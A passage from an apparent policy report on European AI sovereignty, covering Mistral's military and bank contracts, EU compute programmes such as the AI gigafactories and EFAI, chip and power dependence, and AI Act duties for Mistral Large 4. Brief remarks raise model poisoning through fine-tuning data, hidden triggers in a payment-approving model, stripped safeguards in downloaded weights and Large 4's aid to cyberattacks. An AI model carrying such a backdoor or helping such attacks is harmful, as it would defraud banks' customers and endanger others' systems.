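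Strubel's reasoning about networks offers a way to decide when a model's origin matters. France allows foreign technology in a qualified cloud because a European company can run it without the supplier, but it excludes some suppliers from 5G networks because they would need to work directly on the network. A self-hosted model resembles the cloud case, since its developer never has to log in. But French engineers can't read a model's weights the way they can read the source code of a Google update. These are reasons to accept Chinese weights in an advisory tool whose output staff can check, and to refuse them where the output takes effect unchecked.

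### The French armed forces

The French military is Mistral's most prominent defence customer. In March 2025 the Ministère des Armées announced a first agreement between Mistral and AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, to conduct research and turn some products into tools for the forces. The research covered robotics, automation and models small enough to run inside equipment.

Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* reports that a broader three-year agreement followed, which the ministry notified on 16 December 2025. The ministry made it public on 8 January 2026. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports that the agreement gives the armed forces and several linked bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service, access to Mistral's models,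 software and services under AMIAD's supervision.

DefenseMirror's *Mistral AI Wins French Defence Deal to Deploy Advanced AI Systems* reports that the models will run on France's own infrastructure and that Mistral will fine-tune them on defence data. This meets the military's need for confidentiality and continuity about as well as any arrangement could, but someone has to check the fine-tuning data for poisoning. TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* notes that a framework agreement lets the ministry add tools over time instead of committing to a single system. The announcements therefore describe what the forces may use but give no evidence of how well it works.

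GenIAl.intradef, the general-purpose AI tool of France's Ministère des Armées, is advisory. According to the ministry, it answers questions, summarises and translates documents, and turns speech and scanned pages into text. In *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA*, a briefing for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the ministry counted more than 400 uses of AI, but these ranged from ideas to systems in service.

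Mensch told the inquiry that AI was now central to military operations centres, where it supports battlefield decisions and intelligence work, and that France needed AI in autonomous systems if it wanted to deter Russia. He has a commercial interest in making this case because he sells such systems. He also said that Mistral does not claim a say in how the ministry ultimately uses its products, because the army has a democratic legitimacy that a company lacks. Mistral limits itself to explaining how reliable the tools are.

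This makes Mistral a more dependable supplier than a company that might refuse a mission. It also removes an outside check and leaves the ministry almost solely answerable for misuse. In a democracy, the ministry should probably bear that responsibility, as long as parliament and the courts can find out what the models do.

On 19 June 2026, a week after the American export order, the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an essential security interest. The ministry's statement, reprinted in AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), refers to the need to be ready for a major conflict by 2030.

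Mistral's partnership with Helsing, a Munich company that makes military drones and AI software, comes closer to a model that acts. The companies announced it in February 2025 and said they would develop vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions in ordinary language into movements or commands. On a drone, such a model would have to work when the radio link is jammed and there is no time to consult anyone. It would also have to be smaller than Large 4, which needs a rack of chips. The announcement described a plan for joint development and did not show that such a model was ready for combat.

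### Banks, energy and telecoms

Civilian operators have mostly announced office tools and research projects. The table lists the main examples.

| Organisation | Date | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNP Paribas | July 2024 | Access to Mistral's models across the bank | Customer in May 2026, according to Mensch |
| TotalEnergies | June 2025 | Joint laboratory on AI for energy | Customer in May 2026, according to Mensch |
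| HSBC | December 2025 | Several years' access to models on the bank's own systems | Announcement |
| Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial group | May 2026 | 40,000 licences for 19 subsidiaries, with room for 100,000 | Announcement |
| Cloudera, a US data-software company | September 2026 | Mistral models for data that customers keep on site or in a cloud | Announcement |

*CDC Partners with Mistral AI* (Torregano, 2026) gives impressive licence figures for Caisse des Dépôts, but a licence shows only that an employee may use a tool. A bank deciding whether to do the same would learn more from how many staff still use the tool after six months and how often they have to correct its answers.

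HSBC's plan suits a bank's needs fairly well. Its staff would use the models for work such as analysing documents and translating, where an employee can check the result, and self-hosting keeps customers' data inside the bank. A model that approved payments by itself would be riskier, because a criminal who discovered a trigger could move money before anyone noticed.

Mistral (2026) names telecoms, along with finance and manufacturing, as a target of its partnership with Cloudera. Mensch told the inquiry that Europe has about 60 telecoms operators, compared with three in the United States, so each European company has far less to spend on AI. Small budgets make it harder to pay for the spare servers and specialist staff that self-hosting requires.

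The energy industry has the most reason for caution, and Mistral proposes a suitably modest use there. Le Monde Informatique reports that Large 4 could check satellite and aerial images for risks to power infrastructure, such as a tree growing too close to a line. A grid company could try this at little risk if it kept its normal inspection schedule. A false alarm would lead to one unnecessary visit, and an inspector would still eventually see any tree the model missed.

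## Public money, chips and computing power

Mistral used 3,800 chips for about two months to train Mistral Large 4, but a grid company can run it on one or two servers. European governments can keep using the weights they have downloaded for as long as their machines last. If they want a European successor in 2028, someone has to pay for the computers to train it. The EU and its member states are offering several billion euros towards this, mostly for data centres that have yet to be built.

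### Why computing power limits a laboratory

Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, three times as many as running it, because the training program also has to work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each weight. The total is roughly:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model with as many active parameters as Large 4 (49 billion) on an assumed 20 trillion tokens of text would take about 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations. If a recent chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, that is 1.6 million GPU-hours, or about 18 days on 3,800 chips. Doubling both the active parameters and the text would quadruple the computation, so the same cluster would need about ten weeks.

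Developers also need chips for reinforcement learning, for failed runs and for the many small experiments they use to decide how to set up the main training run. A laboratory with too few chips has to train a smaller model, use less text or wait while its rivals move ahead. The chips have to be close together because they constantly exchange updates to the model during training, so ten thousand chips spread across seven countries are much less useful for a single run than ten thousand in one building.

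The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that supports a European frontier laboratory, cites an estimate by Epoch AI that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. The public programmes differ greatly in how close they come to budgets of that size.

| Programme | Who pays | Who owns the result | Who may use it | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
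| 19 AI Factories | EU and participating countries | Mainly public bodies | Researchers, public bodies and companies | In stages; the last six sites were due from 2026 |
| LUMI-AI, part of one AI Factory | EU and a group of countries led by Finland | EU supercomputing body | As above | Planned for around 2027 |
| Up to seven AI Gigafactories | Private consortia build them; EU and states buy computing time | The consortia | European users, plus customers from anywhere | Mid-2028 |
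| European Future AI Initiative | Private partners give money; seven states plan to give computing time | A non-profit laboratory working in open science | The laboratory's researchers | Second quarter of 2027 |

### AI Factories and LUMI-AI

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers, runs the AI Factories. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* describes them as hubs that use its supercomputers to develop generative AI for fields such as health, manufacturing and finance. In practice, a factory is a supercomputer, or part of one, with staff who help outsiders use it. EuroHPC JU chose the six most recent sites in Czechia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain (EuroHPC JU, 2025). Thirteen smaller "antennas" give researchers and companies elsewhere remote access.

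The EU and participating countries have committed over €2.6 billion to the factories and antennas, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*. That is about €137 million per factory if none of it goes to the antennas. The money suits a start-up fine-tuning a model on medical records, but not a company training a rival to Claude. Small companies get help free of charge. When EuroHPC opened the factories to industry in 2025, its "fast lane" offered up to 50,000 GPU-hours per project. Large 4's training took about 110 times as much. Companies could apply for more, but they had to share the machines with other users.

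LUMI-AI, the supercomputer for the AI Factory at Kajaani in Finland, costs €388 million, well above the average. EuroHPC pays up to half the cost of such machines, and the countries in the group pay the rest. For comparison, Mistral borrowed $830 million in March 2026 for its 13,800-chip data centre near Paris, or about $60,000 per chip. At that price, €388 million would buy around 7,000 chips, which gives a rough idea of LUMI-AI's size. A team with that many chips could repeat the training of Large 4 in about five weeks. But one team can seldom use a whole public supercomputer, because researchers from several countries are waiting for their turn.

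### The gigafactory call

The European Commission therefore also wants much larger sites. Regulation 2026/150, adopted at the start of 2026, allowed EuroHPC to support AI Gigafactories, and bidding opened on 30 July. E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* lists four planned sites with 25,000 to 75,000 AI chips each and three with 40,000 to 100,000 each. Together they would hold between 220,000 and 600,000 chips.

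Industry has to lead the bids for AI gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) sets a bid deadline of 12 November and schedules a decision for early 2027, after which the winners have 18 months to start operating. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the opening date. Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of Lidl's parent group, were among those competing for sites when the call opened, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität*.

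News reports value the EU's plan for seven AI gigafactories at anywhere from €1 billion to €30 billion, and all the figures are correct because they count different funds. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that the EU will provide up to €500 million for each of the four smaller sites and up to €1 billion for each of the three larger ones, or up to €5 billion in total. Member states have to match that, which gives the €10 billion in Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). EuroHPC hopes for more than €20 billion of private investment on top. But only about €1 billion was committed, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. Another €4 billion of EU money depends on the budget that starts in 2028, which had not been adopted when the call opened.

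American companies are already building on this scale. By October 2025 Amazon had nearly 500,000 of its own AI chips running for Anthropic in a single project, although each was weaker than Nvidia's best. In February 2026 Amazon told investors that it expected to make about $200 billion in capital investments that year, mostly related to AI. At that rate it would spend the equivalent of the entire €30 billion in about two months. The chips that gigafactories install in 2028 will be faster than today's, but everyone else will also have faster chips by then.

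A gigafactory could still be very useful to a European developer. With 40,000 chips, a laboratory could repeat Large 4's training run in six days, or do ten times as much training in two months. It could do far less if the operator split the chips among hundreds of customers, so a gigafactory's public value depends heavily on how the operator allocates them.

### Who the public purchases help

The EU and member states are promising to buy computing time from each AI gigafactory once it is running, rather than paying part of the construction costs directly. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), by Open Future, a European think tank that works on digital public goods, explains the terms. The Commission estimates that each site will need at least €4–5 billion. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the site's computing infrastructure, and participating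 states must at least match them. For a site with €2.9 billion of computing infrastructure, the EU could therefore buy about €500 million of time, and the states would have to buy at least as much.

Open Future objects that public money guarantees revenue for private owners, who still have to find customers for the rest of their capacity. The tender allows these customers to come from anywhere. It permits "hyperscalers", large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to act as anchor customers in the early years, and allows the services they sell to their own users to be exempted from the site's sovereignty conditions. A European gigafactory meant to reduce Europe's dependence on these companies could therefore need their business to survive.

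This is a serious problem in the case Europeans worry about most, in which Washington orders American companies to restrict their services. Suppose that happened while Microsoft was renting 60 per cent of a gigafactory in Spain. The Spanish owner would still have the building and the chips, but Microsoft might still hold a contract for most of the chips, and if it left, the owner would lose most of its income. The tender requires bidders with a few large customers to present a plan, with deadlines, for finding more European ones. A clause giving European public services priority during a cut-off would help a hospital more.

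The Commission also has a reasonable argument. Banks lend more readily to a data centre that already has a customer, but few European AI companies can commit to buying hundreds of millions of euros' worth of computing time. Without a first commitment, the sites may never be built. Buying computing time also protects taxpayers better than a construction grant, because they pay nothing if a site never opens. The Commission adds that large, predictable orders will encourage companies to design AI processors in the EU and, "in due course", to manufacture them there. This can hardly affect the first machines, since operators will have to order their chips by about 2027, but it might affect the later expansion.

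Governments take on a price risk when they promise to buy computing time years in advance. The cost of a given amount of computing tends to fall as new chips arrive, so a price that looks low in 2027 may be high by 2030. France has made one of the clearest commitments. According to Agence Europe, it will order €100 million of capacity from a gigafactory on French soil for its public administrations, including research and hospitals. At an assumed price of €2 per GPU-hour, that would buy 50 million hours, enough to run about 5,700 chips continuously for one year.

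Open Future also questions whether European customers will need sites this large. Many hospitals and manufacturers would get more from small models and help installing them. If European AI develops that way, the AI Factories are the better approach, and large parts of the gigafactories will serve foreign customers. Nobody can know this in advance, but starting with two or three sites and expanding once they were full would reduce the risk. It would also leave European developers further behind.

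### The European Future AI Initiative

The newest programme pays for research instead of buildings. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission on 2 December 2026, at the Tech Creators Summit in Paris. EFAI is to be an open, non-profit research laboratory. The French presidency's English press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), says the laboratory will take on projects that are too long-term for venture capital and need too much computing power and engineering for a university.

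The plan seems to have grown out of an earlier one called the Frontier AI Initiative. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that the earlier plan's organisers wanted a non-profit laboratory that would attract leading researchers and create new companies, but had not yet settled its funding, location or leadership. Their early research priorities were reinforcement learning, agents, robots and other physical AI, and world models, which predict how a physical scene will change. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) also gives models of the physical world as an example of what EFAI will study.

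The Élysée text says EFAI's first stage will provide "more than 1bn EUR". Private founding partners, including Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have made an "initial seed commitment" of €800 million over five years. If that is part of the billion, at least another €200 million has to come from elsewhere. The figures reported in the press are accurate, but the participating countries are still only "planning to" provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years.

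One hundred million GPU-hours a year is equivalent to running about 11,400 chips continuously. That is three times the number that trained Large 4, and enough to repeat its training 18 times a year. The computing time is also the most valuable part of the package. At €2 per GPU-hour, it would be worth €200 million a year, or €1 billion over five years, which is more than the private partners have promised.

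How much research it would support depends on which chips the countries offer and where they are. Nvidia's A100, which some European supercomputers still use, does roughly an eighth as much arithmetic per hour as a B300. If each of the seven countries contributed an equal share from its own machine, the laboratory would have about 1,600 chips at each site, fewer than half as many as Mistral used. It could run hundreds of experiments that way but would struggle to train one large model. Training one would be easier if a single site, perhaps LUMI-AI or one of the gigafactories, set aside several thousand chips for the laboratory for a few months.

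The private money comes to €160 million a year, enough to pay 400 people €400,000 each with nothing left over. Mistral has raised about $2 billion a year on average, some eleven times as much. *KI-Pionier Uszkoreit will europäische KI bauen* (2026) reports that Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the inventors of the transformer design behind today's language models, thinks building a European AI would take €50 billion, partly to pay for data centres that are available quickly. Uszkoreit wants to build it with his own team, so he has a reason to name a large figure, but even a fifth of it would be several times what EFAI has.

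EFAI may be right, then, not to compete directly. The press release puts its work under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models". A better architecture could let Europeans train strong models with far fewer chips, and a laboratory of a few hundred people has a realistic chance of finding one, though it could well find nothing. Even if it succeeds, it won't give a hospital a replacement for an American model that Washington switches off in 2027. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of that year as the laboratory's expected start. Before then, the Commission has to approve the legal body that will run it, a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, and has promised to speed up the approval.

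Open science also means Google or DeepSeek can read EFAI's results on the day of publication and apply them with many more chips. Europe would keep the researchers and any companies they start, unless an American company buys those companies, as Google bought London's DeepMind in 2014.

Germany is funding companies from the start. SPRIND, its federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is running a €125 million competition to create three European frontier laboratories that train their own models and sell products. An equal split would give each about €42 million, so the winners will soon need private investors. SPRIND says it will support large follow-on funding rounds.

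### Mistral's money and data centres

Mistral's roughly $6 billion in funding is about €5.3 billion at July's exchange rate, slightly more than the minimum cost of one gigafactory. That money has had to cover three years of salaries, research and computing power. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion and became Mistral's largest shareholder.

Mistral used to rent most of its computing power but now also builds its own. If all 13,800 chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel ran all year, they would supply 121 million GPU-hours, a fifth more than seven governments plan to give EFAI. Mistral can't count on using all of it for training, because the same chips may have to handle customers' requests. In February 2026 it also announced a €1.2 billion investment in Swedish data centres, the first of which is due to open in 2027. Its target is 200 megawatts across Europe by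 the end of 2027. Pierre Stock says the 3,800-chip cluster uses 10 megawatts. At that rate, 200 megawatts would power about 76,000 chips.

Mistral and ASML were among eight large companies that pledged joint projects at the December summit, and the two promised to develop more European computing capacity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Another 80 companies presented around 30 projects worth over €3 billion in total. The French presidency says the eight companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's GDP by 2030–2035. That estimate depends almost entirely on assumptions about the projects' success, so it is little help in predicting how many chips Mistral will have.

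Mistral's expansion is probably the quickest route to a stronger European model, because its site near Paris already exists and the gigafactories won't open for another 18 months. But Mistral is a private company that decides what to train and whether to publish the weights, and its lenders expect their money back. A government that wants a say would have to buy the company's products or shares, or offer it cheap public computing time on the condition that it releases open weights. Mistral might accept that condition because it badly needs chips.

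### American chips in European buildings

Nearly all of these computers rely on American chips. Mistral's data centres use Nvidia chips, as does JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer (one that can perform a billion billion operations a second). JUPITER's French counterpart, Alice Recoque, uses AMD chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the leading chips for both Nvidia and AMD. Buying from two suppliers may keep prices down, but an American export ban could cover both.

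A ban would do the most damage to a gigafactory that had been built but was still waiting for its chips. Europe plans to order hundreds of thousands of chips for delivery in 2027 and 2028, so it will be more exposed to a ban in those years than it is now. Operators could reduce the risk by taking delivery early and keeping a stock of spare parts, though chips in storage lose value quickly.

The alliance between Bull and Schwarz Digits combines two layers that European companies do control. Bull, a French supercomputer maker that the French state agreed to buy from the struggling technology group Atos in 2025, builds the servers, the cooling and the network that connects the chips. Schwarz Digits runs data centres and a cloud service, and is spending €11 billion on a site at Lübbenau in eastern Germany with room for up to 100,000 AI chips. This investment is larger than all the public money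 on offer for the seven gigafactories.

Together the two could offer a German ministry a machine that a French company assembled and a German company operates. No American firm would hold the administrator passwords, and neither partner would have to obey an American order to hand over data unless its business in the United States brought it under American law. But the alliance would still need American processors, since Bull built JUPITER around Nvidia's chips and is building Alice Recoque around AMD's. The alliance does make those processors easier to replace, because a European company that designs the whole machine could one day switch to a European processor, whereas a customer of a finished Nvidia system would have to start again.

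AMD, one of EFAI's founders, has good commercial reasons to fund it. Most AI researchers write software for Nvidia's chips, and AMD would gain if a leading laboratory wrote software for its chips. European buyers would also benefit from having a second supplier. But EFAI's governments should make sure that its researchers can choose their own hardware, because the laboratory's purpose is to explore designs that may not suit today's chips at all.

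Foreign shareholders are a smaller problem. Nvidia and several American venture capital firms own stakes in Mistral and might press for a sale to an American buyer, but French law allows the government to block foreign takeovers of companies in sensitive fields such as AI. If it blocked a sale, the government would have to find another investor, which is one purpose of the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund that the Commission is preparing. The fund could invest in AI, semiconductors and satellite communications, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

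### Electricity

At 2.6 kilowatts per chip, as in Mistral's cluster, a site with 100,000 chips would draw about 260 megawatts, and all seven gigafactories together would draw between 0.6 and 1.6 gigawatts. The higher figure equals the full output of France's newest nuclear reactor, Flamanville 3, and comes to about 14 terawatt-hours a year. France alone had net electricity exports of 89 terawatt-hours in 2024, so Europe can generate enough power.

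Delivering enough electricity to one place is difficult. Grid operators around Dublin and Amsterdam have restricted new connections for data centres because the local networks were full. A consortium that must open within 18 months of winning can't wait several years for a new high-voltage line, so the winners will probably be those that already have a grid connection. This favours established data-centre owners and regions with spare capacity, such as northern Sweden and Finland.

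Electricity prices matter less than politicians often suggest. European industry pays considerably more for power than American industry. For a site with 100,000 chips, a difference of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about €115 million a year. An investment of €5 billion, spread over five years, costs €1 billion a year before interest. Expensive power would therefore add roughly a tenth to the annual cost, which doesn't rule out training in Europe. It matters more for inference, where operators compete on price every day.

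Energy supply can also create dependence. Gas-fired plants often set the price of European electricity, and the United States is now the EU's largest supplier of liquefied natural gas. A data centre that runs on Swedish hydropower or French nuclear power is better protected from a gas shortage than one in a region that burns a lot of gas.

### Public purchasing and the June package

Governments can also support European suppliers by buying from them. The Cloud and AI Development Act, central to the Commission's June 2026 industrial package, would do this through four levels of sovereignty for public cloud services. Two of these levels require EU ownership and control. By asking for one of them, a public body could favour European suppliers for sensitive work without a general rule against American companies. The gigafactory call includes a weaker preference, since EuroHPC will vary its funding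 partly according to the range of sovereign services a site offers.

A preference for European suppliers in public purchasing can keep a mid-sized cloud company in business, but it can't pay for a frontier model. In 2025 French public bodies spent only €62 million through their main buying agency on cloud services without the SecNumCloud qualification. If they moved all of that spending to European hosts, the hosts' yearly revenue would rise by little more than 1 per cent of the cost of a single gigafactory. Public bodies also buy through other channels, and banks and energy companies might follow their example, but the extra spending still wouldn't cover the cost of a frontier model.

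A purchasing preference also doesn't determine who uses new data centres. Open Future cites the Commission's impact assessment for the act, which found that European data-centre owners often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts repay the investment faster. Building more data centres in Europe could therefore strengthen the American companies' position unless European customers sign contracts of similar length.

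Two larger plans cover AI more broadly. Krempl (2026), in *Europe's billion-euro offensive*, reports that 19 EU countries want to put over €10 billion into industrial AI through an Important Project of Common European Interest, which lets governments subsidise companies more generously than EU rules normally allow. CNA's *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026) describes a late-November plan to invest €50 billion in AI and quantum computing. Spending even a third of the €50 billion on one or two training clusters with guaranteed time for European developers would do more for the next European model than all the AI Factories together. EU programmes seldom concentrate money this way because every contributing country wants its own site.

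## Regulating models that the state also buys and funds

The European Commission is offering billions of euros for AI data centres, and it also enforces the EU's rules on the models that companies train in them. Those rules are in the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act covers AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and the general-purpose models that many of these systems run on. Mistral Large 4 is a general-purpose model. If its capabilities also make it a systemic-risk model, Mistral has substantial extra safety duties under the Act. Neither Mistral nor the Commission appears to have said publicly whether the model is in that category.

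### What developers must do

A developer that offers a new general-purpose model in the EU must document how it built and tested the model and, on request, show the records to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The developer must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

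The copyright policy mostly concerns how the developer collects text from the web. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that follow the EU's voluntary code must respect signals such as robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages not to visit. They must also avoid sites flagged for copyright infringement and give rights holders a contact for complaints. The training summary is less detailed than many rights holders wanted. A newspaper could use it to find out whether its site was a major source, but not which articles the developer copied.

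These duties already applied when Mistral released Large 3, and the European Open Source AI Index could find no information about the model's training data. A summary may exist outside the files published with the weights. On the day of the release, Liesenfeld (2025) objected on the index's website that nobody could test the model's compliance without documented data.

The developer of a systemic-risk model also has to evaluate it, including by having testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must assess and reduce the risks the model creates across the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the weights from theft. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, and ten for a death.

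| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model under an open-source licence | Systemic-risk model, whatever the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | yes | no | yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | yes | no | yes |
| Copyright policy | yes | yes | yes |
| Public summary of training content | yes | yes | yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | no | no | yes |

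The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, left these duties in place and mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), certain high-risk systems now have until December 2027, and those built into regulated products have until August 2028. The European Commission's *AI Act* counts safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk. A power company that uses a model to control circuit breakers therefore has another year before the rules for that use apply, but the developer's duties already apply.

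The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover below €500 million could therefore be fined more than 3 per cent of its turnover.

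The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU, thinks the requests show that the AI Office now expects developers to have their paperwork ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help it test models.

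### The open-source exemption and Mistral's licence

The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation and from supplying information to other companies. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and share the model. The reasoning is that outsiders can learn much of what they need by examining a published model. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because the weights don't reveal what text they copied.

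The exemption doesn't apply to systemic-risk models, because publishing the weights doesn't reduce the danger that the extra duties address and may increase it, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. A company therefore can't avoid safety testing by publishing the weights of its most powerful model.

Large 4's licence would almost certainly not qualify for the exemption anyway. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 list restrictions that generally disqualify a licence, including limits to non-commercial use, limits based on the number of users, and a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for specific uses. Mistral requires companies of any size to get such a licence if they sell hosted access to Large 4.

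Mistral could reply that nearly all other users can do as they like, and that the guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation. But the clause protects Mistral's income from hosting, and the Commission's list seems aimed at that kind of commercial reservation. Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which has a limit on company revenue, would probably fail too. Large 3's Apache 2.0 licence would pass if Large 3 is not a systemic-risk model.

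Losing the exemption is a small burden for Mistral, far lighter than systemic-risk status would be. It has to write two sets of documents, most of which its business customers would demand anyway.

### Does Large 4 cross the threshold?

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The guidelines let developers estimate this total with the usual formula, 6 × active parameters × training tokens. The two published figures for Large 4's active parameters are 49 billion and 52 billion. Large 4 would therefore reach the threshold at about 34 trillion training tokens using the lower figure, or 32 trillion using the higher.

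Mistral has published the parameter counts, the number and type of chips, and the number of languages in the training data. It has apparently not published the number of training tokens, though its promised technical report may include it. Other developers' token counts fall on both sides of the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025.

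The guidelines also allow an estimate based on the hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the developer achieves. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. The table applies this method to Mistral's 3,800 chips.

| Training time | Share of peak speed achieved | Operations | Compared with the threshold |
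|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 40% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | about equal |
| 60 days | 20% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | about equal |
| 60 days | 40% | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | double |

Training took roughly two months, so Large 4 probably crossed the threshold, unless the chips stood idle for much of that time or ran very inefficiently. Mixture-of-experts models tend to use chips less efficiently than dense ones. But developers also have to count computation used for reinforcement learning and for generating artificial training text, and Mistral did three more weeks of reinforcement learning after the preview.

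Computing power is a crude measure of danger. Mistral's much weaker Medium 3.5 would reach the threshold after only 13 trillion tokens, because it uses all 128 billion of its parameters for every token. Regulators use the measure mainly because developers can calculate it before training and because it doesn't require agreement on which tests matter.

A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the developer must notify before training if it can reasonably foresee that the model will meet it. Steptoe, another law firm, says the AI Office expects developers to estimate total training compute before they start a large training run, because they have to reserve the chips in advance. If Large 4 met the threshold, Mistral should have notified the Commission well before the preview on 6 October.

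Mistral could still contest the classification, because the Act is aimed at models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and Large 4 scores less than half as high as Claude Opus 5.5 on general ability. Mistral undermined this respectable argument by advertising the preview as one of the world's top five models for cyber security. KIberblick reports that Mistral has also acknowledged, from what it observed after the preview, that the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier.

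The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds. In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Large 4 can use tools, and Mistral trained it to work as an agent.

### The code of practice and Mistral's safety framework

Mistral signed the EU's code of practice in the summer of 2025. The code is voluntary, but following it is an accepted way to show compliance with the AI Act, and companies that don't follow it have to convince the AI Office by other means. According to the European Commission, the code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and its third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only the few with systemic-risk models. Mistral's most important commitments, those on safety and security, therefore apply to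 Large 4 only if it counts as a systemic-risk model.

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) often requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. They write a framework that sets out which risks they test for, what level of risk they would accept and who in the company decides. Before each release, they send the AI Office a report on how they applied the framework to the new model. Every signatory must examine four risks, including large-scale cyberattacks. Signatories normally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

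A statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* gives OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best models in mid-2025, as examples of models the chapter covers. Large 4 is well behind today's best models, but it can probably do more in cyber security than those three, which suggests that the chapter should cover it too.

One clause helps companies like Mistral by exempting a model from the chapter's security requirements if it is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 were both public before Large 4 and score higher on general ability, so Mistral might have claimed this exemption until 29 October, when Large 4's own weights became public and no longer needed protection from theft.

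Mistral doesn't appear to have published a safety framework, although it was one of 16 companies that promised at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to do so by February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies with published frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the much smaller Cohere and Magic. Mistral is not on the list and, for the same reason, is missing from *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

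Mistral may have a framework that only the AI Office has seen, because the code requires companies to publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. An unpublished framework would satisfy the regulator, but a hospital choosing between models couldn't read it. Publishing one wouldn't take much work, because METR (2025) has written a sample framework, based mainly on the code, that any developer may copy and fill in.

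In 2025 Mistral's documentation described its open models as "not tuned for safety", so that users could decide on moderation themselves. Mistral now advertises Large 4's refusal rate as the best of any open model it tested. A framework would show how the company would respond to a bad test result, for example how capable at hacking a model would have to be before Mistral kept its weights private.

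### Who tested Large 4 before its release?

Developers can release a general-purpose model in the EU without prior approval. The AI Office can evaluate a model and demand access to it, but is not required to. France has two bodies with relevant skills, but neither has the legal power to stop a release. ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, has the stronger technical staff for testing what a model can do to a network. INESIA, the AI security institute, brings together ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and other state laboratories.

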